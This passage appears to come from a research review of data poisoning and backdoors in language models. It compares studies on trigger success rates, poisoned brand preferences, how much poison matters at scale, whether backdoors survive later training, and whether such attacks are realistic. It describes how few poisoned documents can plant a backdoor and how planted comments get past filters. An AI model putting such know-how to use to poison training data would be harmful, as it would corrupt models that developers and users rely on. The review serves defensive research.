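Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so researchers rarely do it enough times to measure chance variation. Hu and colleagues trained three models for each main result. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models averaged 51.9% but ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. A standard 95% confidence interval for that average would run from below 0% to above 100%.

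The conclusion about size is safer than this suggests, because every 4-billion-parameter model did better than every smaller one with that trigger. The ranges for the two smaller sizes overlap, however. The results with less poison and the unpoisoned models come from single runs.

Studies of attacks need controls, as do studies of a defence's side effects. After fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues' smallest model preferred the attacker's brand 63.9% of the time at the highest share of poisoned data. A matching unpoisoned model of the same size preferred that brand 56.5% of the time, so the poison accounts for only 7.4 points, rather than the 13.9 points suggested by a comparison with an even 50%. *AutoBackdoor* has no such control for its McDonald's recommendations.

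The tested models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest model in the 250-document experiments trained on 260 billion tokens, while leading models now train on more than ten trillion. The same 250 documents would make up about one token in 24 million of a ten-trillion-token training set. That share is at least 38 times smaller than in the largest model tested, a bigger gap than the roughly 22-fold range the experiments covered.

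Fine-tuning studies have tested models closer in size to current ones. Muhamed and colleagues poisoned Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time. But they tested it on only one task, making the model refuse harmless requests.

Hu and colleagues also note that nobody knows how midtraining, with its higher-quality data, affects poison planted earlier.

### The argument over practical risk

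He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that most research assumes an attacker with unrealistic powers. They don't dismiss the threat, but they call for studies of attacks that could happen in practice.

Few papers on poisoning attacks justify the claim that an outsider could add or change the training data, according to a review by He and colleagues. Developers clean web text before training on it, removing unsafe and low-quality pages. They also supervise the people and programs that write instruction and preference data, and often keep these datasets private.

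Their second objection is that an attacker usually controls one stage of training and knows little about the later ones. Poison in the instruction data may lose its effect when the developer later trains the model on human preferences. The review by Fendley and colleagues includes one attack on instruction data that preference training greatly weakened. Even if the poison survives training, examples of correct behaviour in the prompt may suppress it.

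Later pretraining studies address parts of this. Graf and colleagues ran planted comments through a real developer's filters, and about 4% of the comments on pages with comment sections survived. Souly and colleagues showed that adding clean data offers little protection against a simple backdoor. Hu and colleagues answered the second objection most directly, with a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

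But no single attack overcomes both objections. The gibberish backdoor needs only 250 documents, so it's fairly plausible that an attacker could get enough of them into the training data, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it survives the later stages. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survives them, but the version that succeeded 92.7% of the time used about 500,000 documents. If 4% of posted comments got through, an attacker would have to post about 12.5 million. Far fewer might be enough, but nobody has tested that trigger with between 250 and 500,000 documents.

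He and colleagues' case is stronger for instruction and preference data than for pretraining data. Hu and colleagues accept that developers usually curate instruction and preference data privately, which is one reason they studied pretraining. No one has yet done an equivalent of the comment study for these later training stages, for example by measuring how often a dishonest contractor's work gets past a company's checks.

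None of the studies compared here measures how often real attackers try to poison language models, or how often they succeed. Developers are in the best position to find out, because they can search their own training data and test their own models, but they would be likely to miss a successful backdoor.

Researchers could measure attackers' access to training data by publishing harmless marked documents on websites they own, waiting for a public crawl to collect them, and counting how many reach an open training corpus. They could then test both objections in one experiment by training a model on that corpus and putting it through the usual later stages of training.
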